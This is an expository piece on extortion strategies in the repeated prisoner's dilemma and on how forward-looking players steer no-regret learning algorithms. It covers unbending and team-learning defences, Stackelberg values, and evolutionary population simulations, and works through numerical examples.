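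Having more information doesn't protect a learner either. *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma* (2021) studies pairs in which one learner responds to both players' last moves and the other responds only to its opponent's. The better-informed learner became more generous and was exploited. Its learning raised its own score a little and its opponent's much more.

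So one player can end up exploiting another even when neither commits to a strategy or plans ahead. A committed extortioner can choose to be the one who benefits when she faces an adaptive opponent, but neither player can do so when both are learning.

### Making greed expensive

Y can also commit to a fixed strategy that lowers an extortioner's score the more she demands. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a memory-one strategy "unbending" if an extortioner's score against it falls steadily as χ rises and doesn't depend on φ, the number that sets how sharply she reacts to each round. Her best choice is then to lower χ to 1 and accept equal scores.

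Suppose Y plays (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11), the generous strategy from the previous section, with his own move now listed first. His shortfall from 3 will be three times hers:

s_X − 3 = (s_Y − 3)/3.

X meanwhile enforces s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1). Both equations have to hold, so the scores must lie where the two lines cross. Rearranging Y's equation gives s_Y = 3s_X − 6, and putting this into X's equation gives

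s_X = (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1).

The table compares this with what happens when Y gives in and always cooperates:

| Extortion factor χ | X's score if Y gives in | Y's score if he gives in | X's score against unbending Y | Unbending Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 2.38 | 1.14 |

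Demanding more raises X's score if Y gives in but lowers it if he refuses to budge. She still outscores him at every extortion factor above 1, but his refusal moves the scores to a point on the line she enforces that is worse for her than an equal split.

With this strategy, Y gives up 0.41 points a round against an extortioner with χ = 3, compared with cooperating fully, and he has to keep this up until she changes. If he starts adapting, he drifts back to full cooperation and she gets 3.73 a round. If she has already fixed her strategy and stopped responding to him, he keeps losing the 0.41 points indefinitely. Against someone who always defects, his strategy averages 0.69 a round, while defecting too would earn him 1.

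Unbending strategies deter extortion only by opponents who care about their own score. X's lead over Y grows with her extortion factor, from 0.8 points at χ = 2 to 1 point at χ = 3 and 1.24 at χ = 10. A player who wants to beat Y by as much as possible will therefore raise her factor, even though this lowers her own score.

Y doesn't need to recognize extortion to use this strategy, since it also earns him 3 points a round with anyone who cooperates. Chen and Fu show that every zero-determinant strategy with a baseline above 1 and a factor above 1 is unbending. So is (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), a strategy that an optimization program had already found for the ordinary repeated game. Win-stay lose-shift is not unbending with the usual payoffs.

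Win-stay lose-shift becomes unbending in a harsher prisoner's dilemma, in which the two players together get less when only one defects than when both do. Take payoffs of 2 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating against a defector. An extortioner with χ = 2 still enforces s_X = 2s_Y, but now both scores can be negative. Against win-stay lose-shift she averages −0.45 and her opponent averages −0.23, because the relation she enforces makes her lose twice as much. Whether an extortioner can guarantee never scoring below her opponent therefore depends on the payoffs.

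### Whether an unbending player can steer a learner

An unbending Y may be able to steer X even if she doesn't start as an extortioner. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) let X adjust how often she cooperates after Y cooperates and after he defects. They used the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. If Y uses an unbending zero-determinant strategy, X always learns to cooperate.

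Other unbending strategies are less reliable. In one of Chen and Fu's examples, with b = 2 and c = 1, Y plays (1, 1/2, 0, 1/8). Suppose X never cooperates after Y defects. She averages 0.4 points a round if she also never cooperates after Y cooperates, 0.385 if she does so one time in three, and 1 if she always does. Full reciprocity is far better for her, but a learner who starts below one third and improves in small steps will move towards constant defection.

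*Outlearning extortioners* also covers the case where both X and Y adapt. A parameter sets how fast Y learns relative to X. At one extreme Y is fixed and steers X, and at the other X is fixed and Y adapts, as in Press and Dyson's original problem. In between, the two influence each other, and learning faster has a drawback, because a player who quickly takes every immediate gain is easier to steer. Chen and Fu found that a Y who learns fast can still bring about cooperation, but only if he remains somewhat unbending. They acknowledge that real players may not recognize extortion and may stop resisting too soon.

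### A learner who also looks at the other's score

An unbending player has to ignore their immediate interest for as long as it takes. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) investigated a player who keeps learning but has different aims. Both players use memory-one strategies and occasionally consider a slightly altered version of their strategy. A selfish learner adopts the new version if it would raise their score against the other player's current strategy.

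The alternative is "fairness-mediated team learning". At each step, a player using this rule pursues one of two aims, chosen at random:

- With efficiency as the aim, they adopt the new version if it would raise the two players' combined score.
- With fairness as the aim, they adopt it if it would bring the two scores closer together.

The player usually aims for efficiency when the scores are nearly equal and becomes more likely to aim for fairness as the gap widens.

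McAvoy and colleagues first paired two selfish learners in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so that mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection earns nothing. They started the players with random strategies, let them learn until neither had changed strategy for 10,000 steps, and repeated this 100,000 times. Only about 6% of the runs ended in mutual cooperation. Even fewer ended with the players taking turns cooperating, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection.

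When one of the two learners switched to team learning, most runs ended in mutual cooperation, even though the other learner remained selfish. The difference was even clearer when both players began by always defecting. Pairs with one team learner reliably escaped mutual defection, which two selfish learners never did.

While both players defect, their scores are equal and low, so the team learner tries to raise the total by cooperating now and then. It loses points at first. But if the team learner cooperates more often after the other player has cooperated, cooperating starts to raise the selfish learner's score too. If the selfish learner takes advantage instead, their scores become unequal, and the team learner switches to closing the gap. Before long, the selfish learner's best reply is to cooperate.

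Both aims are necessary. When McAvoy and colleagues removed fairness, the learner tended to cooperate unconditionally while the selfish partner defected. With fairness alone, the players got equal but low scores. A mixture of fairness and selfishness did about as well as selfishness alone.

A team learner changes which moves are most rewarding for the other player without predicting how that player will learn, so its rule is much simpler than Ann's calculations against Ben. But it needs to know the other player's payoffs, which a selfish learner can ignore. A person who misjudges those payoffs could mistake exploitation for a fair deal.

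Whether team learning would survive in competition with selfish learning depends on how soon players judge the results. McAvoy and colleagues put both rules in a population where the more successful rule spreads, and varied the number of learning steps before the comparison:

| Learning steps before comparison | Result with b = 2 and c = 1 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
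| About 20 to 60 | Either rule can win, depending on how common it is at the start |
| More than about 60 | Team learning takes over |

This happens because team learners give up points early on by cooperating. Players who drop a learning rule almost as quickly as they revise their strategies see that loss but not the cooperation that follows. When players changed rules slowly enough for learning to finish, team learning spread from an initial share of one player in a thousand.

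These results compare only two rules, and neither is a committed extortioner. Team learning also has no advantage in games where selfish learners already reach the highest combined score, even if they split it unequally, because evolution in the model selects rules only by their average score.

Against a fixed extortioner, a team learner would partly give in. With χ = 3, every point the learner gains over mutual defection widens the gap by 2 points, so the more he cooperates, the more his concern for fairness discourages him from cooperating further. McAvoy and colleagues found the same reluctance when they reanalysed the play of people who had unknowingly faced extortionate computer programs.

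## What a forward-looking player can gain from a learning algorithm

The adaptive players who give in to an extortioner revise a whole strategy, including how they respond to the other player's last move. Many learning algorithms are simpler and choose an action each round according to how well each action has done so far. A forward-looking player can steer these learners too, without using a zero-determinant strategy. In some games she can earn more than any fixed commitment would bring her, but in the prisoner's dilemma she gains almost nothing.

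### Commitment, reputation and teaching

The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the best average score a player can get by committing to a one-round strategy if the other player then plays a best response to it.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 in equilibrium and earns 16. If one firm can commit first, it does best to produce 6. The other firm's best reply is then 3, so the leader earns 18, its Stackelberg value, and the follower earns 9.

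The leader has to resist temptation, because once the other firm is producing 3, she would earn 20.25 by cutting her output to 4.5. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed that a reputation can take the place of a binding commitment. In their model, one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once and can see everything that happened before. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that she always plays the action she would most like to commit to. If she is patient enough, she then gets at least nearly her Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium. (Their version of the payoff allows commitment to a single action but not to a random mixture.)

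Suppose a patient player's opponents start with a 1% belief that she is committed to her favoured action, and give her the reply she wants whenever they think she is at least 50% likely to play it. Each time they think it less likely than that and she plays it anyway, their belief that she is committed more than doubles. A probability can't exceed 1, so she can surprise them at most six times, and six bad rounds barely lower her long-run average payoff.

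These opponents reason correctly from what they see, but other economists have put a rational player among people who learn by rules of thumb. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, added one to a large population whose members expect new partners to behave as their past partners did. If the rational player changes how one partner behaves, that partner's later partners have different experiences, and the new behaviour can spread, so she sometimes has reason to give up points now.

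Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, studied this kind of behaviour as "strategic teaching", in which a player who understands how others learn chooses moves to influence what they learn. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested a teaching model on about 25,000 observations from 28 experimental sessions. The model fitted the data only modestly better than one in which players are in equilibrium but make random errors, which is weak evidence that people teach deliberately.

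The easiest learner to control is one who best-responds to the opponent's last move. Schipper (2011), in *Strategic control of myopic best reply in repeated games*, worked out how to play against such an opponent. In one market game where prices can't fall below zero, the best plan is a repeating cycle of moves.

In the two-firm example above, the leader can earn more by cycling through different outputs than by committing to one. She first floods the market with just under 12 units. The price drops to zero and she earns nothing that round, but the other firm responds by producing almost nothing in the next. She then produces 7.2 and earns 34.56. The other firm raises its output to 2.4, she produces 4.8 and earns 23.04, and then she floods the market again. She averages 19.2 a round, compared with 18 from committing to a fixed output. The other firm averages 3.84, compared with 9.

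### What a no-regret learner guarantees

A learner that looks only at the last round has no protection against this. Computer scientists have mostly studied learners that come with a guarantee about their regret. A learner's regret is the amount that the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the learner earned. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

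Ben, who lost 40 to 10 to Ann, was not a no-regret learner. Ann defected in seven of the ten rounds and cooperated in three. If Ben had defected throughout against those same moves, he would have scored 7 + 15 = 22, so his regret was 12 points. His mistake was to compare what he earned by cooperating in nine rounds with what he had earned by defecting in one quite different round.

No-regret algorithms avoid this mistake by keeping a running total for every action, including the ones they didn't play. If a learner sees only the payoffs it receives, it has to estimate the other totals by occasionally trying each action. A common example, multiplicative weights (also known as Hedge), plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × the action's running total), where η is the learning rate, so an action that falls well behind soon gets very little probability.

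An algorithm is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose running total of payoffs is well below another's. Multiplicative weights and several other popular algorithms are mean-based, at least with suitable settings.

Swap regret is a stricter test. For each action the learner played, it measures how much more the learner could have earned by playing some other action in all of those rounds, and it adds up these gains. A no-swap-regret learner also keeps this total small relative to the length of the game.

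### Securing the Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied how well a player who knows both players' payoffs can do against a no-regret learner. They proved that this player, whom they call the optimizer, can get an average score as close as she likes to her Stackelberg value in a long enough game, even if she doesn't know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

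In the proof, the optimizer starts from her Stackelberg strategy, to which the action she wants from the learner is a best reply. Other actions may be equally good replies, so she adjusts her strategy slightly to make the one she wants strictly better than the rest by some margin m. She then plays the adjusted strategy in every round.

Each time the learner plays an action other than the one the forward-looking player wants, it earns at least m points less on average than the wanted action would have earned. If it does this k times, its regret is at least mk. Its regret must become negligible relative to the number of rounds, so k must too. The learner therefore plays the wanted action in nearly every round, and the forward-looking player gets nearly her Stackelberg value.

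In the market example, suppose both firms choose whole-number outputs and the optimizer always produces 6. The learner earns 9 by producing 3 and at most 8 by producing anything else. The number of rounds in which it doesn't produce 3 therefore can't exceed its regret.

The adjustment step requires that the learner have no redundant action, meaning one it could always replace with another action or a mixture of others without lowering its payoff. Otherwise the optimizer may be unable to make the action she wants strictly best for the learner.

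### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Playing the same strategy in every round doesn't take advantage of the learner's memory. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which the optimizer gains much more by changing her behaviour halfway through. The optimizer chooses the row, and her payoff comes first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

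(The 0.1 stands for a number that their proof makes as small as necessary.)

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0, even though playing Bottom against Right would give her 2. If she plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives her −2. If she plays it half the time or less, no reply gives her more than 0 on average.

Now suppose she plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, against a learner that always plays the action with the highest running total. Leaving ties aside, this happens:

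| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

After the first half, the running totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses a point per round and falls behind Right after 50 rounds. Mid is now the learner's best action because it earns 1 point per round, but its total takes the whole second half to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right after Left falls behind, and the optimizer gets 2 points per round.

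She averages 0.9 points per round over the whole game, and the average approaches 1 as the 0.1 shrinks. Real mean-based algorithms sometimes play other actions, especially when two totals are close, but Deng and colleagues proved that this lowers her average by a negligible amount in a long game.

The strategy works because the learner gives round 1 as much weight as round 999. The learner must also have at least three actions, because with only two, the optimizer can't get more than her Stackelberg value in the long run.

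### Why swap regret limits the gain

The learner in this example has large swap regret, because playing Mid in the 450 rounds when it played Right would have earned it 450 more points. A no-swap-regret learner would have moved to Mid sooner, and the optimizer would then have lost 2 points a round.

Deng and colleagues proved that no optimizer can average more than her Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. We can group the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the optimizer played Top and Bottom in some proportions, and Right must be very nearly a best reply to those proportions if the learner has no swap regret. The optimizer could therefore have committed to that mixture and received the same reply, so her average in this group can't exceed the best she could get by committing, which is her Stackelberg value.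 The same bound holds for every other group, and therefore for her average over the whole game.

A no-regret learner with only two actions gets this protection automatically. Replacing one action with the other wherever it occurs is the same as playing the other throughout, and ordinary regret already compares the learner's results with those of always playing a single action.

A no-swap-regret learner can still do badly, because the Stackelberg value may favour the optimizer. In the market example, the learner's firm would earn 9 and the leader 18.

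### Whether a predictable learner is worse off

Durmann and Kleber (2026) argue in *Mean-Based Algorithms* that it can be misleading to call mean-based learners exploitable, as researchers often do. They show that the learner in Deng and colleagues' example has no regret. In the version above, it finishes with 0 points. Against the same moves, it would also have earned 0 by always playing Mid or always playing Right, and −450 by always playing Left. Durmann and Kleber conclude that such learners are predictable but not necessarily exploitable. They also cite studies of pricing and other repeated games in which the learner gains along with the optimizer.

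An optimizer's gain needn't come at the learner's expense. If the optimizer had played her half-and-half Stackelberg strategy, the learner would also have earned nothing by replying with Right.

But a learner can have no regret and still lose a lot. Durmann and Kleber describe a repeated auction in which the seller attracts an algorithmic buyer with low prices and later raises them. The buyer keeps bidding high because of the earlier bargains. According to *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025), a seller in this kind of auction can take the full value of the trade from a mean-based buyer, which is more than she could get from a strategic one. That buyer has no regret either. Regret is measured with the seller's prices held fixed, so it leaves out what the buyer lost because its own bidding encouraged her to set those prices.

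### Why this doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Because defection is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner earns at least 1 point less for each round in which it cooperates than if it had defected throughout. Its regret is therefore at least as large as the number of rounds in which it cooperates. If it has no regret in the long run, it must end up defecting in nearly every round.

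No strategy lets the optimizer change this. Suppose the learner's regret is never more than three times the square root of the number of rounds, which is roughly what multiplicative weights guarantees with these payoffs. In 10,000 rounds, the learner can cooperate at most 300 times. Even if the optimizer gets 5 points each time, she gets at most 1 point in each remaining round, so her average can't exceed 1.12. In a million rounds, it can't exceed 1.012. Her Stackelberg value is 1, because defection is the learner's best reply to anything she commits to.

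An extortioner has no more success. If the learner always cooperates with the χ = 3 extortioner, it earns 1.91 points a round. The extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, so constant defection against those same moves would have earned the learner 3.55. The learner's regret is therefore 1.64 points a round, but a no-regret algorithm's average regret must fall towards zero. The learner moves towards defection, the extortioner stops cooperating, and both end up with about 1 point a round.

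The learner could never have earned the 3.55 points by defecting, because the extortioner cooperated that often only in response to cooperation. Regret does not account for this, since it compares actions against a fixed record of the opponent's moves. The learner avoids extortion by giving up the 0.91 points a round that it could have gained by complying. Two such learners also end up defecting against each other, although each could have earned 3 points a round if both had cooperated.

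Extortion therefore works only against an opponent that compares whole strategies or notices how its moves affect later rounds. For example, a learner might cooperate for 200 rounds, defect for 200 rounds, and compare the results. Against the χ = 3 extortioner, it would average about 1.9 points per round while cooperating and little more than 1 while defecting, so it would learn to cooperate. Press and Dyson's adaptive players were of this kind.

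Whether a learner gives in to extortion depends on what it compares, and a learner that makes more far-sighted comparisons can be easier to extort. Until we know how people learn, we can't use the theorems about no-regret learners to conclude that people are safe from extortion, or the theorems about adaptive players to conclude that they aren't.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

Even in games where steering the learner benefits the optimizer, she must find a good plan. To predict a mean-based learner's next action, she needs little more than the running totals of what each of its actions would have earned. Deng and colleagues therefore describe her task as steering a point through a space with one dimension for each of the learner's actions. Each of her moves shifts the point, and its position determines the learner's reply. They left open how to compute the best path.

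Assos and colleagues proved that no efficient method for planning against a learner can work for games in general unless P = NP, which would mean that a huge class of apparently hard problems is easy. Their optimizer knows all the payoffs and faces a learner that uses multiplicative weights with a known learning rate. They showed how to turn a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every distance is 1 or 2, into a game of this kind. An efficient method for planning against the learner would then also find nearly the shortest tour, which is known to be hard. Any efficient method must therefore sometimes fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round, however long the game.

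Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners. They also found that letting the optimizer choose a random mixture of actions in each round doesn't make the problem easier, although it does for some related problems.

These results offer a learner little practical protection. They concern the worst cases among games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Assos and colleagues list several settings in which efficient methods exist, including games where each player has two actions, learners with a small memory, and certain auctions and contracts. An optimizer may also do well without the best plan, as in the game with Top and Bottom, where she needed to switch only once.

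Planning is also easier in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the optimizer can best-respond to the learner's current mixture in each round, and her total will fall short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret. But she also has less to gain, because her total can exceed what she could guarantee against any opponent by at most the learner's regret.

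*No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how this gain depends on the learning rate for a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. A slow learner takes a long time to abandon bad actions, and the optimizer profits in the meantime. A fast learner overreacts, and the optimizer can profit by alternating between actions. With a learning rate that balances these two effects, the optimizer's extra winnings grow only as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gain per round shrinks to zero.

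### Several learners at once

An optimizer who faces two or more learners may not even get her Stackelberg value. In *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, D'Andrea (2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 point if they choose matching actions and nothing otherwise. The optimizer, who has only one action, earns 1 if they settle on one match and 0 if they settle on the other. If they start on the match that gives her 0, neither learner ever has regret, and they stay there. She then earns 0 in every round, although her Stackelberg value is 1, because that value assumes the learners settle on the equilibrium she prefers.

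In a second example, the learners cycle through three outcomes, and the optimizer's average payoff is −1/3. This is less than she would get even if the learners settled on the equilibrium that is worst for her. D'Andrea proves that the optimizer can still secure a lower value, which assumes that the learners play the correlated equilibrium that is worst for her.

Learners also find it harder to protect themselves from manipulation when there are several of them. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, imagine sellers who use pricing algorithms in an online marketplace whose owner tries to steer them. They call a group of algorithms non-manipulable if the owner can't do better by varying her strategy over time than by playing the same strategy in every round. A single no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it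 has no swap regret. But several sellers can each have no swap regret and still be manipulable as a group.

Collina and colleagues constructed algorithms that protect the whole group of sellers, who don't need to know the owner's payoffs to use them. But all the sellers have to use them, and the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Collina and colleagues also proved that no efficient no-regret algorithms can provide this protection in every game, unless Nash equilibria are much easier to find than computer scientists believe.

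### What the optimizer needs to know

Everything so far assumes that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that she can't always discover them during play, even when she has narrowed them down to two candidates. Whatever method she uses, some no-regret algorithm will make her fall short of her Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two cases. A no-regret learner can make some moves that lower its payoff without any lasting effect on its average, and those moves can mislead an optimizer who is trying to work out its payoffs.

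The forward-looking player can succeed if she knows more about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues describe two cases. In one, the learner has two actions and always adjusts in a direction that raises its payoff. In the other, it uses a standard gradient-based method with settings she knows. In both, she experiments to estimate the learner's payoffs, then commits to a strategy with a small safety margin in case her estimate is slightly off. The experiments take up a negligible share of a long game.

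A machine-learning model could supply some of the missing knowledge. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an optimizer who receives one of two forms of advice about the learner. A simulator predicts the learner's next move from the history of play, while a payoff prediction estimates what the learner gains from each outcome. They judge advice by how much the optimizer earns when she uses it, so a prediction can be wrong in many details and still count as good if it leads her to a strategy that earns nearly as much as she would with a correct one.

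Against some no-regret learners, the number of rounds the optimizer needs to find a near-Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with her number of actions. Handina and colleagues proved that an accurate enough simulator reduces this to polynomial growth for a large set of games. She can do much of her experimenting on the simulator, without the learner observing it.

Their results are less encouraging when she can't tell whether the advice is accurate. Handina and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee in general that she gets nearly her Stackelberg value if the payoff prediction is good and has no regret if it is bad. The two aims conflict because committing usually means passing up a better immediate reply. The leader who produces 6 units while the other firm produces 3 has a regret of 2.25 points a round for as long as she relies on the commitment.

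## Whether extortion survives in evolving populations and tournaments

Extortion is harder to sustain in a population than between two fixed players, because players meet many partners and can copy anyone who is doing well. An extortioner does well while most of her partners give in to her. But others then copy her, and two extortioners who meet each earn only the 1 point for mutual defection.

### How the simulations work

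A typical simulation gives a strategy to each of a fixed number of players and has them all play the repeated game with one another. The computer then picks a player and a role model at random. The player copies the role model's strategy with a probability that increases with d, the role model's average score minus the player's. A common formula for this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−δd)), where δ determines how much scores matter. With δ = 1, players copy someone a point ahead of them 73% of the time and someone a point behind them 27% of the time. The computer repeats this copying step many thousands of times.

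Occasionally a player switches to a new strategy instead of copying one. Biologists call this mutation, but it can also represent people experimenting. Researchers often assume that mutations are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. They then calculate the new strategy's fixation probability, the chance that it takes over when only one player starts with it. In a population of N players, a strategy that scores exactly as well as the others has a 1/N chance of taking over by luck. Selection favours a new strategy if its chance is higher than that.

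Luck matters less as the population grows, so researchers often leave it out of models of very large populations. In those models, a strategy's share grows whenever its average score is above the population's average.

### Extortioners and cooperators together

Suppose a large population contains only χ = 3 extortioners and players who always cooperate. The row player's average scores are:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a cooperator |
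|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 3.73 |
| **Cooperator** | 1.91 | 3 |

Neither extortion nor cooperation can eliminate the other, because a lone player of either strategy earns more than the rest of the population, and others start to copy that player. A lone extortioner earns 3.73 among cooperators who earn 3, and a lone cooperator earns 1.91 among extortioners who earn 1.

Let x be the share of extortioners. Extortioners earn an average payoff of x + (41/11)(1 − x), and cooperators earn (21/11)x + 3(1 − x). These are equal when x = 4/9. Cooperators do better when x is above 4/9 and extortioners do better when it is below, so the population always returns to 4/9.

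Everyone then averages about 2.52 points a round, although they could all have had 3. An extortioner still outscores each cooperator she meets by nearly 2 points a round, but four ninths of her partners are extortioners, and she gets only 1 point a round with each of them.

With the usual payoffs, the extortioners' share settles at 2(χ − 1)/(2χ + 3). Greedier extortioners become more common, but they also end up poorer:

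| Extortion factor χ | Share of extortioners | Everyone's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 2.79 |
| 3 | 44% | 2.52 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.13 |
| 10 | 78% | 1.68 |

In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe and colleagues derived the corresponding result for the donation game, where extortioners and cooperators settle at a ratio of c(χ − 1) to b + c. They also point out that other strategies can invade this mixture. In the χ = 3 example, a player who always defects gets 5 from cooperators and 1 from extortioners, for an average of 3.22, so defection spreads.

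### Why extortion needs a small population

Hilbe and colleagues then simulated populations with five available strategies: extortion, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, constant cooperation and constant defection. Extortion was never the most common. They also showed that in a direct contest, win-stay lose-shift always earns more than extortion if the population has more than 1 + χ members.

Putting one win-stay lose-shift player among extortioners with χ = 3 shows where this threshold comes from. With the usual payoffs, he has a surplus of 0.45 over mutual defection against each extortioner. Each extortioner has a surplus of 1.36 against him, but none against the other extortioners. In a population of four, each extortioner has three partners, so her average surplus is 1.36/3 = 0.45, the same as his. In a population of five, hers falls to 0.34, and he has the highest average score even though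 he scores less than his opponent in every match. In a population of a hundred, hers is little more than 0.01.

Generosity spreads for the same reason. In the earlier example, one of two χ = 3 extortioners raised her baseline from 1 to 1.4, which added 0.1 to her own score and 0.3 to her partner's. If she does this in a population of ten, she gains 0.1 with every partner. Each of the other nine gains 0.3 from only one of their nine partners, or 0.03 on average, so she moves ahead and others copy her. In a population of three, the other two players average a gain of 0.15 each, more than her 0.1, so her generosity dies out. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe and colleagues accordingly found that extortion is stable only when the extortion factor is large enough for the size of the population.

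The five-strategy simulations might have left out a strategy that would have helped extortioners, so Hilbe and colleagues also let mutants adopt any memory-one strategy and recorded how often the population used strategies close to extortion. With their settings, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, strategies resembling win-stay lose-shift took over and average scores rose.

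This success of win-stay lose-shift depends on the payoffs. In the donation game, a constant defector alternates between b and 0 against it, averaging b/2, while two win-stay lose-shift players get b − c each. Win-stay lose-shift therefore resists defectors only if b is more than twice c.

Extortion is also weak when strategies can remember more than one round. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, paired 164 strategies, many with long memories, against each other. For each pair, they simulated populations of 2 to 14 players and measured how often a single newcomer took over. An extortioner with χ = 4 ranked 16th as an invader in populations of 2, but 81st in populations of 3 and 145th in populations of 14.

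These models show only whether extortion spreads, which may not matter to an extortioner whose own partners give in.

### Extortion as a stepping stone to cooperation

Extortion can help a population reach cooperation even though it doesn't last. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed only constant defection and win-stay lose-shift, the population often stayed in defection for a long time. A single win-stay lose-shift player among defectors averages half a point a round, less than any defector, so the strategy rarely spreads.

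An extortioner among defectors scores exactly what they do, because she soon stops cooperating too. Her strategy can therefore spread by chance. Once extortioners are common, cooperating with them earns more than defecting, and win-stay lose-shift can start to spread and then replace them. Tit-for-tat can similarly help a population move from defection to win-stay lose-shift.

In the *Adaptive Dynamics* paper, Hilbe and colleagues tested how much this matters by banning every mutant close to an extortioner. Average scores fell at every population size. In large populations, the players hardly ever reached cooperation, although the banned strategies are the ones that do worst against themselves.

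The populations in this model never settle permanently. Extortion leads them from defection to generosity. Among generous players, those who always cooperate do as well as everyone else, so they can spread by chance. But they don't punish anyone, so once they are common, selfish strategies do well again and the population can return to defection.

How much a population needs extortion to escape defection depends on how mutation works. In the experiment with banned strategies, a mutant's strategy was always close to its parent's, so a population of defectors had to change in small steps. When Hilbe and colleagues let mutants adopt any permitted strategy, much more cooperative players could appear among the defectors and invade directly, and populations spent more time cooperating. Under every mutation scheme they tried, though, average scores were close to the minimum in small populations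 and rose with population size.

### Generous and "good" strategies

The generous strategy (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) loses to a χ = 3 extortioner by 1.5 points to 2.5. It can still replace extortion in a large population, as these scores for the row player show:

| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Generous player** | 1.5 | 3 |

A generous player earns half a point more than an extortioner would against the same partner, whoever that partner is. Generous players therefore have the higher average in any mix of strategies, although they lose every match against an extortioner.

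Stewart and Plotkin, who named generous strategies, proved a more general result in 2013. According to Hilbe and colleagues, generous strategies can replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy in a large enough population. Many generous strategies are also "evolutionarily robust", which means that no mutant has a better than 1/N chance of replacing them in a population of size N.

The mathematician Ethan Akin found a wider class of strategies that protect cooperation, which he called "good". In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) call them partner strategies and give two conditions. Two players who both use the strategy must end up in mutual cooperation. If the other player's defections reduce the user's payoff below the mutual-cooperation payoff, the other player's payoff must end up below it too.

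For memory-one strategies, we can find out which ones are good with a short calculation. Suppose X always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so p₁ = 1. Over a long game, she has to stop cooperating as often as she starts again. If v_CD, v_DC and v_DD are the long-run frequencies of those outcomes, with X's move first, then

(1 − p₂)v_CD = p₃v_DC + p₄v_DD.

Compared with mutual cooperation, Y gains 2 points in a CD round, loses 3 in a DC round and loses 2 in a DD round:

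s_Y − 3 = 2v_CD − 3v_DC − 2v_DD.

Using the first equation to replace v_CD gives

s_Y − 3 = [2p₃/(1 − p₂) − 3]v_DC + [2p₄/(1 − p₂) − 2]v_DD.

Both brackets are negative if p₃ < 1.5(1 − p₂) and p₄ < 1 − p₂. Then Y can never average more than 3, and he can average 3 only if both players cooperate in practically every round.

Tit-for-tat passes this test, and so does the generous strategy above. Always cooperating fails because p₂ is 1. Win-stay lose-shift is exactly on the boundary with the usual payoffs because p₄ and 1 − p₂ are both 1, so a constant defector can average 3 against it. Extortioners fail because they sometimes defect after mutual cooperation.

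If everyone uses the same good strategy, nobody can gain by switching. But a good strategy can still lose individual matches, and in a small population that can be enough to eliminate it. "Rival" strategies, which never let the other player score more, do better in small populations. They include extortion and always defecting.

Murase and Baek looked for strategies that are both partners and rivals, even when players sometimes make mistakes. No memory-one strategy is both. They found eight among the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, and about 7 trillion among the roughly 18 million trillion that remember three.

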